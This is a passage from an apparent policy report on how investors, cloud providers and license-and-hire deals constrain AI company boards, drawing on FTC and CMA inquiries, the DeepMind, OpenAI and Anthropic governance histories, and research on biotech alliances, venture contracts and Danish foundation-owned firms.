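Other companies have used versions of the same arrangement. Among them, Adept built AI agents, Character.AI makes chatbots that play characters, Scale AI prepares training data, Windsurf makes a coding tool, Groq designs AI chips and Hume AI makes voice software. Most of the prices come from press reports. Semafor reported Adept's, CNBC reported Groq's and the *Wall Street Journal* reported Character.AI's. The US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) also cites the *Journal*'s figure.

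| Deal | Reported price | Who moved | Hirer's earlier tie | What became of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Almost the whole team | Investor and lender | Turned to business customers under new managers |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | About $330 million | The chief executive, other co-founders and part of the staff | No known investment | Carried on with a much smaller team |
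| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 of 130 employees | Cloud provider | Kept its chatbots but stopped building its own large models |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49% of the shares, without votes | The chief executive and a small group | Investor and customer | Lost large customers and cut 14% of its staff |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 people in all | No known investment | Cognition, another coding company, bought the rest |
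| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $20 billion | The founder, the president and about 90% of the staff | No known investment | Kept its cloud service under its former finance chief |
| Google and Hume AI, January 2026 | Not disclosed | The chief executive and about seven engineers | No known investment | Continued under a new chief executive |

Meta bought shares in Scale AI instead of a licence, but the effect was similar, because Scale's investors received cash and its founder left to run Meta's AI work.

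In three of the seven cases, the company that hired the staff was already a backer. An existing relationship helps a company learn which employees matter and what they are working on, but Google and Nvidia hired staff without one, so a board cannot remove the risk of such a deal by choosing its investors carefully.

Founders have a conflict of interest in these deals. They usually sit on the board, and they know the technology best, so other directors rely on them to judge an offer. They are also negotiating their own next jobs. The FTC staff noted that Suleyman became head of Microsoft's AI division, that Character.AI's Noam Shazeer became one of three leaders of Google's Gemini models, and that Adept's chief executive took over one of Amazon's AI units. A board can exclude the founders from its deliberations, but the remaining directors then have to value a company that may be worth much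 less once the founders leave.

### Windsurf and Microsoft's rights

OpenAI agreed in the spring of 2025 to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, according to press reports. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology would apparently have extended to Windsurf's once OpenAI owned it. Microsoft sells a competing coding product, GitHub Copilot. OpenAI and Microsoft argued over the licence's reach during their restructuring talks. Bloomberg reported that Windsurf did not want Microsoft to have its technology, and that OpenAI could not get Microsoft to agree to an exception.

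OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate expired in July, and Google announced its own deal the same day. If the reports are right, Microsoft needed no threats to stop the purchase, only to keep a right it already had while OpenAI also needed its consent to restructure. The reports relied on anonymous sources, so OpenAI may have had other reasons for letting the purchase lapse. Microsoft gained little from the outcome, since Google is also its competitor.

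Windsurf was also in a poor position to wait. In June, after the first reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, Anthropic had cut most of the company's direct access to Claude models with less than a week's notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TechCrunch that it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic depends on suppliers too, and as Windsurf's supplier it used the kind of leverage that its own backers have over it.

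TechCrunch reported that about half of Google's $2.4 billion went to Windsurf's investors and half to the people Google hired. More than 200 employees stayed behind with over $100 million of company cash, and many of them were at first going to get nothing from the deal. Three days after the Google deal, Cognition agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf and promised every remaining employee a financial share in the purchase. The Information reported that within a month Cognition had cut 30 jobs and offered the other employees money to leave.

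### What a board can do against a hiring offer

A *non-solicitation clause* is a promise not to recruit another company's staff. A board can ask a backer for one when signing an investment or cloud contract, while the backer still wants something from the company. The clause binds only the company that signed it, so promises from Windsurf's investors would not have stopped Google. It also usually forbids only approaching employees, so the backer could still hire those who apply.

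Competition law limits these promises too. American law treats a standalone agreement between employers not to recruit each other's staff as illegal, and the US Justice Department sued Google, Apple and four other companies over such agreements in 2010. A narrow, temporary clause that protects a real collaboration is easier to defend. The board cannot solve the problem by barring its employees from joining a competitor, because California voids most contracts that do so. Even a valid claim may only make hiring the staff more expensive. By Bloomberg's figures, about a twentieth of what Microsoft paid in total went to buying off claims by Inflection and its shareholders.

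Retention pay rewards people who stay until a certain date. In the walkout example given earlier, staying was worth 100 if everyone stayed and nothing if everyone left, and the backer offered jobs worth 70. Suppose the board promises 25 to everyone who stays, however many colleagues leave. Leaving then makes sense only if more than 55% of colleagues leave, compared with 30% before. The average value of staying rises from 50 to 75, so the model predicts that people stay. The promise works only if employees believe that a company that had lost half its staff could still pay them, so the board would have to set the money aside in advance. If the backer raised its offer to 80, the model would again predict that people leave. Bonuses that employees must repay if they leave are a weaker tool, because a California law that took effect in 2026 restricts them.

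Vesting terms determine when employees fully own the shares they have been promised. People who leave early lose their unvested shares, which discourages them from going unless the new employer makes up the loss, as Microsoft promised OpenAI's staff in 2023. Many contracts speed up vesting when someone buys the company, but a license-and-hire deal is not a purchase, so the employees left behind may get nothing. A board can write the contracts to cover such deals too, which would protect those employees and make them less likely to resent the directors. But once people own all their shares, they have less reason to stay. Anthropic has tied votes as well as money to staying, because its employees lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor.

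The board's strongest formal power is to refuse the licence. Microsoft's worry about lawsuits suggests that the licence is worth a lot to a hirer. But directors cannot refuse a resignation, and California's courts will not keep someone out of a new job merely because they will inevitably use what they know. If the board refuses and the staff leave anyway, the investors lose their payout and the company is left with a trade secrets lawsuit instead of cash. The power is therefore most useful before anyone resigns, when the board can still use it to negotiate better terms for the people who remain.

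Investors often have consent rights. Delaware law requires a shareholder vote before a company sells substantially all its assets, and standard American venture capital contracts treat an exclusive licence of nearly all the technology as a sale. A non-exclusive licence may fall outside both rules. Boards and investors could close this gap by requiring consent for any large licence that coincides with the founders' departure.

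Size protects the largest AI companies better than any of these clauses. Brad Lightcap estimated that replacing the OpenAI staff's shares in 2023 would have cost $25 billion, about 29% of the company's $86 billion valuation. The same fraction of an $852 billion valuation would be almost $250 billion. Staff probably own a smaller fraction now, but an offer to everyone would still be ruinously expensive, though an offer to thirty leading researchers would not be.

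### What the US Federal Trade Commission's staff found

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over contracts and internal documents about their partnerships. Its staff published their report a year later, but they removed confidential details and often wrote of "at least one" partnership without naming it, so readers usually cannot tell which company a finding is about.

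FTC staff found that cloud providers had rights that do not depend on votes. In at least one partnership, the provider's leaders could advise the AI developer's executives, and at least one provider received advance notice of important decisions. Another developer effectively could not release a model on its own service before offering it through its partner's cloud. This restriction could matter for safety, because a board might want to try a new model on a small group of the developer's own customers before selling it more widely.

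Some partners placed engineers inside each other's companies. One respondent called these engineers "the primary vehicle" for transferring technology and know-how. A provider with this arrangement would already have worked with the other company's researchers and would know which ones to hire. One provider told colleagues that its partnership was a "bridge" until its own model could compete.

Two other findings bear on which side could hold out longer in a dispute. One provider tracked its partner's weekly revenue, so it could estimate when the partner would run short of money. Nothing in the report suggests that the partner could see as much of the provider's accounts. One provider also calculated that if its partner could not raise more funds, it would recover the cost of the data centres by reselling the capacity or using it itself. Computing power was very scarce at the time, and some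 developers waited months for chips. Satya Nadella's description of Microsoft's early investment as a "one-way door" applies to an earlier period, when few other customers wanted such machines. Recovering the cost would become harder again if supply caught up with demand.

The FTC staff said their report was not a formal legal or economic analysis. They listed possible harms, such as the cost of changing suppliers, but did not find that anyone had broken the law. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, went further in the agency's press release, saying that these partnerships can "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) dissented in part, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak.

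### Material influence in British merger law

The CMA can review a deal only if it gives one company a new level of control over another. British law recognises three levels. The highest, a controlling interest, normally means a majority of the votes. The next, de facto control, is the practical ability to determine a company's policy. The lowest, *material influence*, is the ability to affect that policy significantly. "Policy" here means how the company behaves in its markets, including its strategy and its ability to meet its commercial goals.

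Material influence can come from votes, board seats or a computing contract on which the company depends. The CMA says in a footnote to its decision on Google and Anthropic, *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), that it may also consider whether a company would avoid some strategies because it expects them to cause conflict with the investor. The test can therefore cover a board that gives way to an investor without being asked.

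A backer that can veto proposals has influence, but it has control only if it can also decide what the company does instead. Even without control, a backer with a veto over money or partners may be able to stop a mission-minded board from making the choices its mission requires.

### The UK decision on Microsoft and OpenAI

Altman's dismissal and return prompted the CMA to investigate whether Microsoft had moved from material influence over OpenAI to control of it. The CMA invited comments on 8 December 2023, formally launched the inquiry on 4 March 2025 and announced its decision the next day, according to the timetable in *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). It concluded in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" but not control.

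The CMA found that Microsoft had probably held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but the finding had no legal effect. The CMA had only four months to act on that influence, and it chose not to because OpenAI then sold nothing in the UK. Microsoft admitted during the inquiry that it had held material influence all along, which did it little harm because the CMA could no longer act on it.

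OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither influence nor control, but later changed its account. In September 2024 it described, with examples, how Microsoft could use its position over five "critical inputs". A few weeks later it added that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights over OpenAI's planned restructuring to gain more influence. The CMA thought this would be consistent with a high degree of influence. OpenAI was by then preparing to negotiate the restructuring with Microsoft, so it had a reason to complain to a regulator, but the CMA also relied on internal documents from both companies.

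The documents described cases in which Microsoft had affected OpenAI's business. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about collaborating with a company whose software competed with Microsoft's, and the collaboration did not go ahead. Microsoft's control of computing had also made it harder for OpenAI to work with some companies that used other clouds. But OpenAI also raised money from new investors and made a deal with Apple, which Microsoft eventually seemed content to allow. The CMA also cited a Microsoft document from August 2023, three months before the crisis, in concluding that Microsoft was in a position to do something to OpenAI's supply of computing, but it redacted the verb describing what Microsoft could do.

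On the crisis itself, the CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver". It gave these reasons:

- The board had not consulted Microsoft about the dismissal and gave it less than an hour's notice.
- Microsoft had very little direct contact with the directors afterwards and dealt mainly with Altman and other executives.
- Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's staff and executives organised the petition and put pressure on the board themselves.
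- Microsoft gave its views on the new directors through Altman, and its role in choosing them was "not decisive".

The evidence from Musk's lawsuit agrees with most of this and weakens only the CMA's finding that Altman's dismissal was unconnected with concerns about Microsoft. Helen Toner's later testimony about the release of GPT-4 suggests that the board had a grievance against Microsoft too. The CMA may have meant only that Microsoft's conduct was not the reason for the dismissal, which could still be true.

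Critics thought the CMA had been too lenient. Heise's *Microsoft & OpenAI* argues that if Microsoft could in effect decide who runs OpenAI, it had de facto control. This argument overlooks the role of OpenAI's own staff. The campaign group Foxglove said the CMA had been "defanged", according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*.

A better criticism is that the CMA judged the partnership as it stood in March 2025, and gave weight to changes Microsoft had announced that January, which let OpenAI buy computing elsewhere. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut lessons from the CMA’s Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry* points out that important terms changed during the inquiry. The decision therefore does not settle whether Microsoft had control in November 2023, when it was still OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. The inquiry may even have helped OpenAI by giving Microsoft a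 reason to relax its terms before the CMA decided.

### The UK decisions on Anthropic's backers and Inflection

The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. The CMA had no power to review the partnership because Anthropic's UK revenue was below £70 million and the two companies did not together supply a quarter of any UK market. The decision is therefore not a finding that Anthropic was independent of Amazon.

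The CMA found in November 2024 that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes or board seat, and its agreements to supply computing and sell Claude were not exclusive. To Anthropic's knowledge, none of the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust had ever worked at Google. The CMA also searched the companies' internal documents for other kinds of influence and found none. This is the best available evidence on how Google behaved towards Anthropic, but it predates the much larger computing and funding contracts of 2026.

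Both inquiries found rights that are not in Anthropic's charter. Amazon and Google could each consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. Google's right was in a private side letter first signed in October 2022, and the CMA learned of it only in April 2024, through its inquiry into Amazon. The CMA gave Google's right less weight partly because other investors had the same or similar rights. These rights guaranteed investors a hearing with the managers on whom the board relies, but the managers did not have to take their advice. It is not public whether the rights remained in force after the stock market listing.

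Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships* explains that, in an earlier case, the CMA found Microsoft's agreements with the French developer Mistral too small to make Mistral dependent on it. Inflection was the only one of these cases in which the CMA found it had the power to review a deal. Microsoft argued that it had merely hired people who chose to resign. The CMA replied that Microsoft had gained a team with shared projects and ways of working that could start on its products at once, which it could not have got by recruiting individuals one at a time. It added that hiring a team with the relevant know-how can count as a merger even if no other assets change hands.

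The CMA still cleared the deal, because Pi had few users and competitors could copy its features. So a board that opposes a license-and-hire deal has some hope of help from the CMA, but mainly if its company is a strong competitor in the UK.

### Later inquiries, and what competition law leaves out

Other authorities reached similar conclusions about Inflection. The European Commission considered the deal a merger but could not review it after the national authorities that had requested a review withdrew their requests in September 2024. Germany's Federal Cartel Office agreed that it was a merger but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for a review. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the US Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the Character.AI deal to avoid merger review. In January 2026 Ferguson, by then the FTC's chair, told Bloomberg that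 the agency would look at whether such deals were structured to avoid review. No authority is known to have undone such a deal.

These inquiries are useful mainly for the facts they uncover. Authorities can compel companies to hand over documents that directors, journalists and small shareholders never see, and they can check what executives say against what they wrote at the time. But companies ask the authorities to redact the details that would matter most, and the authorities look only for harm to competition.

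Promoting competition can conflict with a public mission. A merger authority might see no harm in a backer pressing an AI company to release a model before its safety tests were complete, because customers would have one more product to choose from. The same authority might object if two companies agreed to delay dangerous models. When a research team moves to a larger company, the authority asks whether customers lose a competitor. In 2023, OpenAI's directors also had to ask who would oversee the researchers' work after such a move, a question that merger law made nobody responsible for answering.

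## Evidence from earlier deals and from other industries

Before selling the company to Google in 2014, DeepMind's founders tried to settle who would oversee their researchers' work. Later, a charitable funder and a wealthy investor each tried to buy a say in an AI company's safety decisions. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but economists have studied similar bargains in biotechnology, venture capital and foundation-owned companies. One of their samples covers more than 1,600 start-ups.

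### DeepMind's ethics board and its talks with Google

DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010 to build AGI, did not have to sell because it had plenty of cash and planned to pay for its research by designing games. Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* (2019) that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, spent much of 2013 negotiating terms. Google paid $600 million and signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology if the company ever built any. One of Hodson's sources said that all three founders sat on the panel.

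Hodson relied largely on anonymous sources, and neither company has published the agreement. If his account is right, the agreement had the same weakness as the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. It protected the founders only after an event that is very hard to define, and left Google in charge of the budget until then.

DeepMind soon depended on that budget. In 2017 it spent £200 million on staff, billed other companies in Google's group £54 million for its services, and lost £282 million. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division and, five days later, said it would absorb DeepMind's health team. The hospitals that worked with DeepMind got three days' notice. The health team had its own independent review panel, but one member, Mike Bracken, had already quit because he thought it was mostly for show, people familiar with the matter told Hodson. The panel's head,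 Julian Huppert, thought its freedom to speak publicly made it stronger than Bracken believed, but it could not prevent the takeover.

The founders also spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure, such as one used by nonprofits. Google ended the talks in April 2021, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Google reportedly thought independence made little sense after it had put so much money into DeepMind. Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review their work. Seven years after the sale, the founders had less formal protection than they had at the start, or at best an old agreement that would take effect only once AGI was developed.

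Their practical freedom lasted longer. Hodson thought it came from the staff, many of whom felt closer to Hassabis than to Google and might have left for Facebook or Apple if Google had overruled him. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put Hassabis in charge. He stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to become chairman, and his successor as head of the unit reports to Google's chief executive, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

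Nolan (2026) reports in *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* that several engineers feared the barrier between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites a report that Hassabis had voluntarily left daily management about a year earlier because he found it unfulfilling. Even so, his stepping back was bound to weaken an arrangement that relied on employees' loyalty to him.

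Leaders do not always gain leverage when their staff can leave easily. In 2019 Google had reason to fear that DeepMind's researchers would follow Hassabis out. In one week of June 2026, Nolan reports, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis, to Anthropic. These departures gave DeepMind's leaders no extra leverage over Google, because the researchers went to competitors one by one. Google had hired Shazeer less than two years earlier in its costly deal with Character.AI, so a backer that pays heavily for a researcher may not keep them for long.

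### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that regards advanced AI as a possible catastrophic risk, gained influence over OpenAI through a grant. Its *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) announced $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy received no shares, but its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw the company's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected this involvement to do more good than the money.

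The price of the board seat looks very low beside Microsoft's $13 billion commitment, which came with no vote on the board, but OpenAI may not have offered the seat for the money. Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the sum meant too little to OpenAI to explain the deal, and that OpenAI's real gain was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. A comment quoted in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* partly supports this, describing Altman as happy to have Open Philanthropy join but untroubled if it declined. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, also advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky. OpenAI was probably willing to give him a seat because it expected him to agree with its leaders on most things.

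Karnofsky stayed on the board for about four years, a little longer than the grant lasted. He left in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year and voted two years later to dismiss Altman. The grant did not entitle Open Philanthropy to name a successor, so the money did not buy Toner's vote, although her connection to the organization may have helped her get the seat.

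Karnofsky's effect on OpenAI is hard to judge. According to the same discussion, he got the company's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but nobody can easily tell what would have happened without him. During his term OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary and took its first $1 billion from Microsoft. No published record shows whether he resisted either step or improved its terms.

Open Philanthropy deliberately avoided becoming OpenAI's main source of money. It warned that an organisation may answer mainly to a funder that supplies most of its budget, and that the funder's advice can then distort the organisation's decisions. This was considerate, but it left Open Philanthropy with little leverage over OpenAI when the grant came up for renewal. A donation of the same size today would cover a few hours of OpenAI's spending, so a charitable funder would have to offer something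 other than money, such as expertise or public credibility.

### Jaan Tallinn's investments in DeepMind and Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, bought shares in AI companies because he feared the technology. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, 2023). A company that took his money would need less from investors who cared only about profit, and he could speak up about risk as a shareholder.

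Jaan Tallinn was an early backer and director of DeepMind. His fund owned about 1% of the company, according to a comment, apparently his own, quoted in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. Any rights that came with those shares ended when Google bought DeepMind. The sale made money for all the early investors, but even those who had invested to influence the company no longer had shares to vote.

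Tallinn had more influence at Anthropic, where he led the first funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. He did not want a board seat himself and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety specialist at Open Philanthropy. Tallinn's money helped put Muehlhauser on the board for about three years, until 2024, when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, appointed its first director. Tallinn probably achieved more there than he gives himself credit for, though Anthropic's founders wanted such safeguards anyway.

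Tallinn concluded in 2023 that "Plan A failed". He was disappointed that Anthropic and other companies he had funded would not sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models. On the podcast Manifold in April 2026, he said that each of Anthropic's stakeholders had less of a voice as the company grew. He had played no direct part in the company's decision to delay releasing its Mythos model, and decisions had sped up so much that he found it hard to follow them from outside the San Francisco area.

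In an earlier Manifold interview, Tallinn explained that he tried to stay a small investor so that his money would not speed the companies up. An investor who wants to influence a company without helping it grow has to accept little leverage. Displacing other investors' money also works only while money is scarce. Anthropic's public share sale in November 2026 raised about 750 times as much as the round Tallinn led, so an investor of his size could no longer displace any major investor.

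### Who gets control in biotechnology alliances

Biotechnology offers far more cases. Since the 1980s, young research companies have signed alliances with large drug makers, which pay for development and can later manufacture and sell the drug. Like AI companies, these companies have scientific talent and little income. Their partners often have their own laboratories and products.

In *The Control of Technology Alliances* (1998), Josh Lerner and Robert Merges examined 200 contracts in which one company funded another's drug research. They listed 25 control rights, such as the management of clinical trials and of manufacturing, and counted how many each contract gave to the funder. Research companies with more money gave up fewer rights. A company whose shareholders' equity was one standard deviation above average gave up about a tenth fewer. The drug's stage of development had no clear effect,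 although one might expect a company with a nearly finished product to bargain harder.

This fits the prediction that cash gives a board more power to refuse, but the effect is modest and may have another explanation. Research companies with better science can raise more money, and they would probably keep more control even without the extra cash.

Lerner, Hilary Shane and Alexander Tsai tried to separate the two explanations in *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?* (2003). They again used 200 biotechnology agreements, signed between 1980 and 1995, but compared periods when raising money on the stock market was easy with periods when it was hard, because no single company's science determines the state of the whole market. In lean periods, research companies relied more on alliances and tended to give most of the control to the larger partner. Those one-sided agreements were significantly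 less successful than other alliances at developing drugs. The parties were also unusually likely to renegotiate them once the market recovered.

Selection could still account for some of this. The best companies can wait for a better market, so the ones that sign in bad times may have weaker drugs. But weak drugs alone would not explain why the parties reopened the agreements when money became available again. It is more likely that the research companies had given up control because they were short of cash, and that both sides gained when the companies got some of that control back.

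OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft followed a similar course. OpenAI accepted exclusivity when money was scarce and gained more commercial freedom once other backers appeared. Unlike the biotechnology companies, OpenAI had a public mission to protect, and its board lost the power to declare AGI in the same renegotiations that improved the company's commercial terms. Counting control rights would show only a partial gain for OpenAI, and Lerner and his colleagues had no reason to ask who outside the alliance might lose.

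An AI company may also find it harder than a biotechnology company to wait for a better market. A typical biotechnology alliance covers one drug or one line of research, so the research company can give up rights to one project and keep the others, whereas a computing contract supports nearly everything an AI company does. A biotechnology company also keeps its drug patents if its scientists resign, while AI researchers take much of what they know with them. These differences suggest that an AI company short of money would have to give up more than the biotechnology figures imply.

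### Corporate investors who might take the technology

A young company that takes money from a large one risks teaching a competitor how its product works. In *Swimming with Sharks* (2008), Riitta Katila, Jeff Rosenberger and Kathleen Eisenhardt used 25 years of data on young companies in five American technology industries to test what made a company more likely to take investment from an established corporation instead of safer partners such as venture capital firms.

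Founders took corporate money when they needed large sums or manufacturing capacity, which established companies were best placed to supply. They also did so more readily when they could protect themselves through secrecy or by waiting to bring in the corporation until the technology had matured and was harder to copy. Katila and colleagues concluded that young companies have more power in these negotiations than their size suggests, because they can choose when to deal and with whom.

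Gary Dushnitsky and Myles Shaver found a similar caution in *Limitations to Interorganizational Knowledge Acquisition* (2009), a study of 1,646 start-ups from the 1990s. Corporations were less likely to invest in start-ups in their own industry when patents and similar protections were weak, but this pattern disappeared when protection was strong. They attributed the pattern to founders who would not show their inventions to a company able to imitate them.

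AI companies have the first motive that Katila and colleagues identified, since only a few corporations can supply computing power on the scale they need, but their defences are weaker. OpenAI took money from Microsoft more than three years before it released ChatGPT, so it did not wait until its technology had matured. Secrecy is also difficult when the model runs in the investor's data centres and, as US regulators found in some partnerships, the two companies place engineers in each other's offices. OpenAI also licensed its technology to Microsoft, and so gave up secrecy towards its investor by contract.

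Both studies follow companies only until the investment, so they cannot show whether founders with better defences kept control afterwards. Companies whose founders refused every corporate investor may also have failed for lack of money. That danger would be extreme for an AI company that refused to deal with any large cloud provider, so directors of AI companies have less freedom to choose their partners, and that freedom is what protected the companies in Katila and colleagues' sample.

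### Venture contracts that shift control when results are bad

In most young technology companies, investors get board seats and votes. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg examined 213 investments by 14 American venture capital firms in 119 companies for *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003). They recorded separately who had a claim on profits, who could vote, who could appoint directors and who would be paid first if the company failed.

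Investors controlled a majority of board seats in about 25% of cases and founders in about 14%. In the rest, neither side had a majority, so independent or jointly chosen directors could decide. Many contracts made these rights depend on financial results, such as earnings, or technical ones, such as approval of a new drug. If the company did badly, investors could take full control. As results improved, founders kept or regained more control. If the company did very well, investors typically gave up most of their control but kept their share of the profits.

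This is close to the arrangement that Aghion and Bolton had derived in theory. But Kaplan and Strömberg studied contracts rather than disputes, so they could not show that investors entitled to take over a struggling company could run it successfully. The investors seem to have worried about this, since roughly 70% of the contracts restricted founders from working for a competitor and about 40% made founders earn their shares by staying. AI companies in California can rarely rely on restrictions against working for a competitor, and a large company can lose many people besides its founders.

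Brian Broughman and Jesse Fried's *Renegotiation of Cash Flow Rights in the Sale of VC-Backed Firms* (2010) examines sales of Silicon Valley companies whose contracts entitled investors to be paid before founders and employees. Investors sometimes gave up part of this money to get a sale through, but usually not much. They were more likely to do so when the company's legal arrangements gave founders and other ordinary shareholders more power to hold up the sale. A right to refuse therefore won its holders some money even against investors with strong contracts, which supports the prediction that such rights work best when their holders need only refuse.

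OpenAI and Anthropic have departed from the usual venture contract. Neither gives investors control of its board if revenue disappoints, although Google can defer money if Anthropic misses its targets. Anthropic's trust reversed the usual pattern by gaining directors as time passed or the company raised more money. In Kaplan and Strömberg's sample of venture contracts, founders typically kept control when the company was thriving. This suggests that investors might stop accepting the AI companies' terms if one of them needed a rescue, since that is when venture investors normally expect to take over.

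### Companies that foundations control

Northern Europe has long experience with company owners that cannot use the profits for private gain. In Denmark, a company's founder can donate a controlling stake to an industrial foundation, a self-governing body with no owners and a purpose written into its charter. Such foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The Carlsberg Foundation dates from 1876, so this kind of control can outlast a company's founders by several generations.

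In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and colleagues compared Danish companies under different types of owner and found that foundations kept their companies longer than other owners. Foundation-owned companies also borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. An earlier study by Thomsen and Caspar Rose (2004) found that foundation-owned companies listed on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse than others. The survival figures partly reflect selection, because founders are more likely to give a foundation a company that is already successful. But the performance figures are evidence against the common fear that a company must decline if nobody with a personal stake in its profits controls it.

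Foundations have kept control of companies partly by holding a larger share of the votes than of the capital. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds a little over a quarter of Novo Nordisk's shares but about three quarters of the votes. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter once required it to own more than half of the brewer's capital, which limited how many shares Carlsberg could sell to other investors. In 2007, as Carlsberg prepared a large takeover, the foundation changed its charter to require only a quarter of the capital but still a majority of the votes. This let Carlsberg raise money from other investors while the foundation kept control.

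Danish law also helps, because a public authority supervises the foundations and they cannot freely rewrite their charters or dissolve themselves. In 2002 the charitable trust that controls the American chocolate maker Hershey tried to sell the company, but dropped the plan after local residents protested and Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court. The case suggests that such supervision is worth having, since a mission-bound owner may also want to sell, and then only an outsider could stop it.

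The foundations also use their powers. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation disagreed with Novo Nordisk's directors over how quickly to renew the board. The chairman and six other directors left, and the foundation's chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over as chairman of the company. The staff did not threaten to resign together. But the foundation was replacing directors rather than a popular chief executive, no competitor had offered to hire the whole company, and Novo Nordisk would have kept its patents and factories if staff had left. The foundation also wanted better commercial results, so the company's investors had little reason to object on principle.

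The Danish foundations are generally chartered to look after the company they own and to give money to research or other good causes. Both purposes depend on the company making a profit. The foundations have rarely had to ask a company to withhold its most profitable product for the public's sake, so their survival does not show that an owner could keep doing so against the wishes of investors and staff.

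The companies' finances differ just as much. A brewer can usually pay for its growth from earnings and modest borrowing, while OpenAI spends far more than it takes in. Special voting rights prevent new shares from diluting a foundation's control, as at Carlsberg, but they do not help a company that must keep returning to the same few suppliers for money. Although the OpenAI Foundation can appoint every director of OpenAI's for-profit company, those directors may be unable to afford to refuse the suppliers' terms.

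More directly applicable evidence comes from Hansmann and Thomsen's *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), a study of more than a hundred Danish companies. They measured what they call managerial distance, the degree of separation between a foundation and the company it controls, which is greater when the two have separate boards. Companies with more distance from their foundations were more profitable, probably because foundation directors judge a business more clearly when they are not also running it. This is a correlation, and it concerns profit rather than a public mission. But directors who have already approved a deal for the company should find its effect on a mission at least as hard to judge as its effect on profits, and at OpenAI nearly the same people sit on the foundation's and the company's boards.

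## How a board should weigh a backer's offers and objections

People who agree that backers can put pressure on AI companies still give boards conflicting advice. Some recommend writing the mission more firmly into the charter, and others prefer finding more suppliers and saving more cash. Two legal scholars at Harvard think a board should accept some of the pressure, while two former OpenAI directors think no board can resist it for long unless governments step in.

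### Writing the mission into the charter

The lawyers who drafted Anthropic's trust rely on legal structure. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic's founders expected AI to become immensely powerful and saw that outside laws did not yet constrain the companies building it. The founders also believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. They therefore wanted a structure that would commit the company to its mission and still let investors make money. Backers know in advance that a director appointed by trustees can refuse them without risking the seat.

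A comment on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* replies that such a trust has to act against people with enormous financial incentives, and that OpenAI's crisis showed how far real power can differ from power on paper. Gad Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2025) questions the theory behind giving control to independent outsiders, because founders and investors normally control a start-up. Weiss considers the experience of two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, too little to judge the idea by.

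Even a charter that worked perfectly would bind only one company. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) use "mission guardians" to mean people who choose their own successors and can overrule investors. If only one or two AI companies have guardians, they argue, competitors will take up the profitable projects that the guardians turn down. This is a serious problem when competitors are close behind, though a company months ahead of the others can still gain time by holding back.

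### Depending less on each backer

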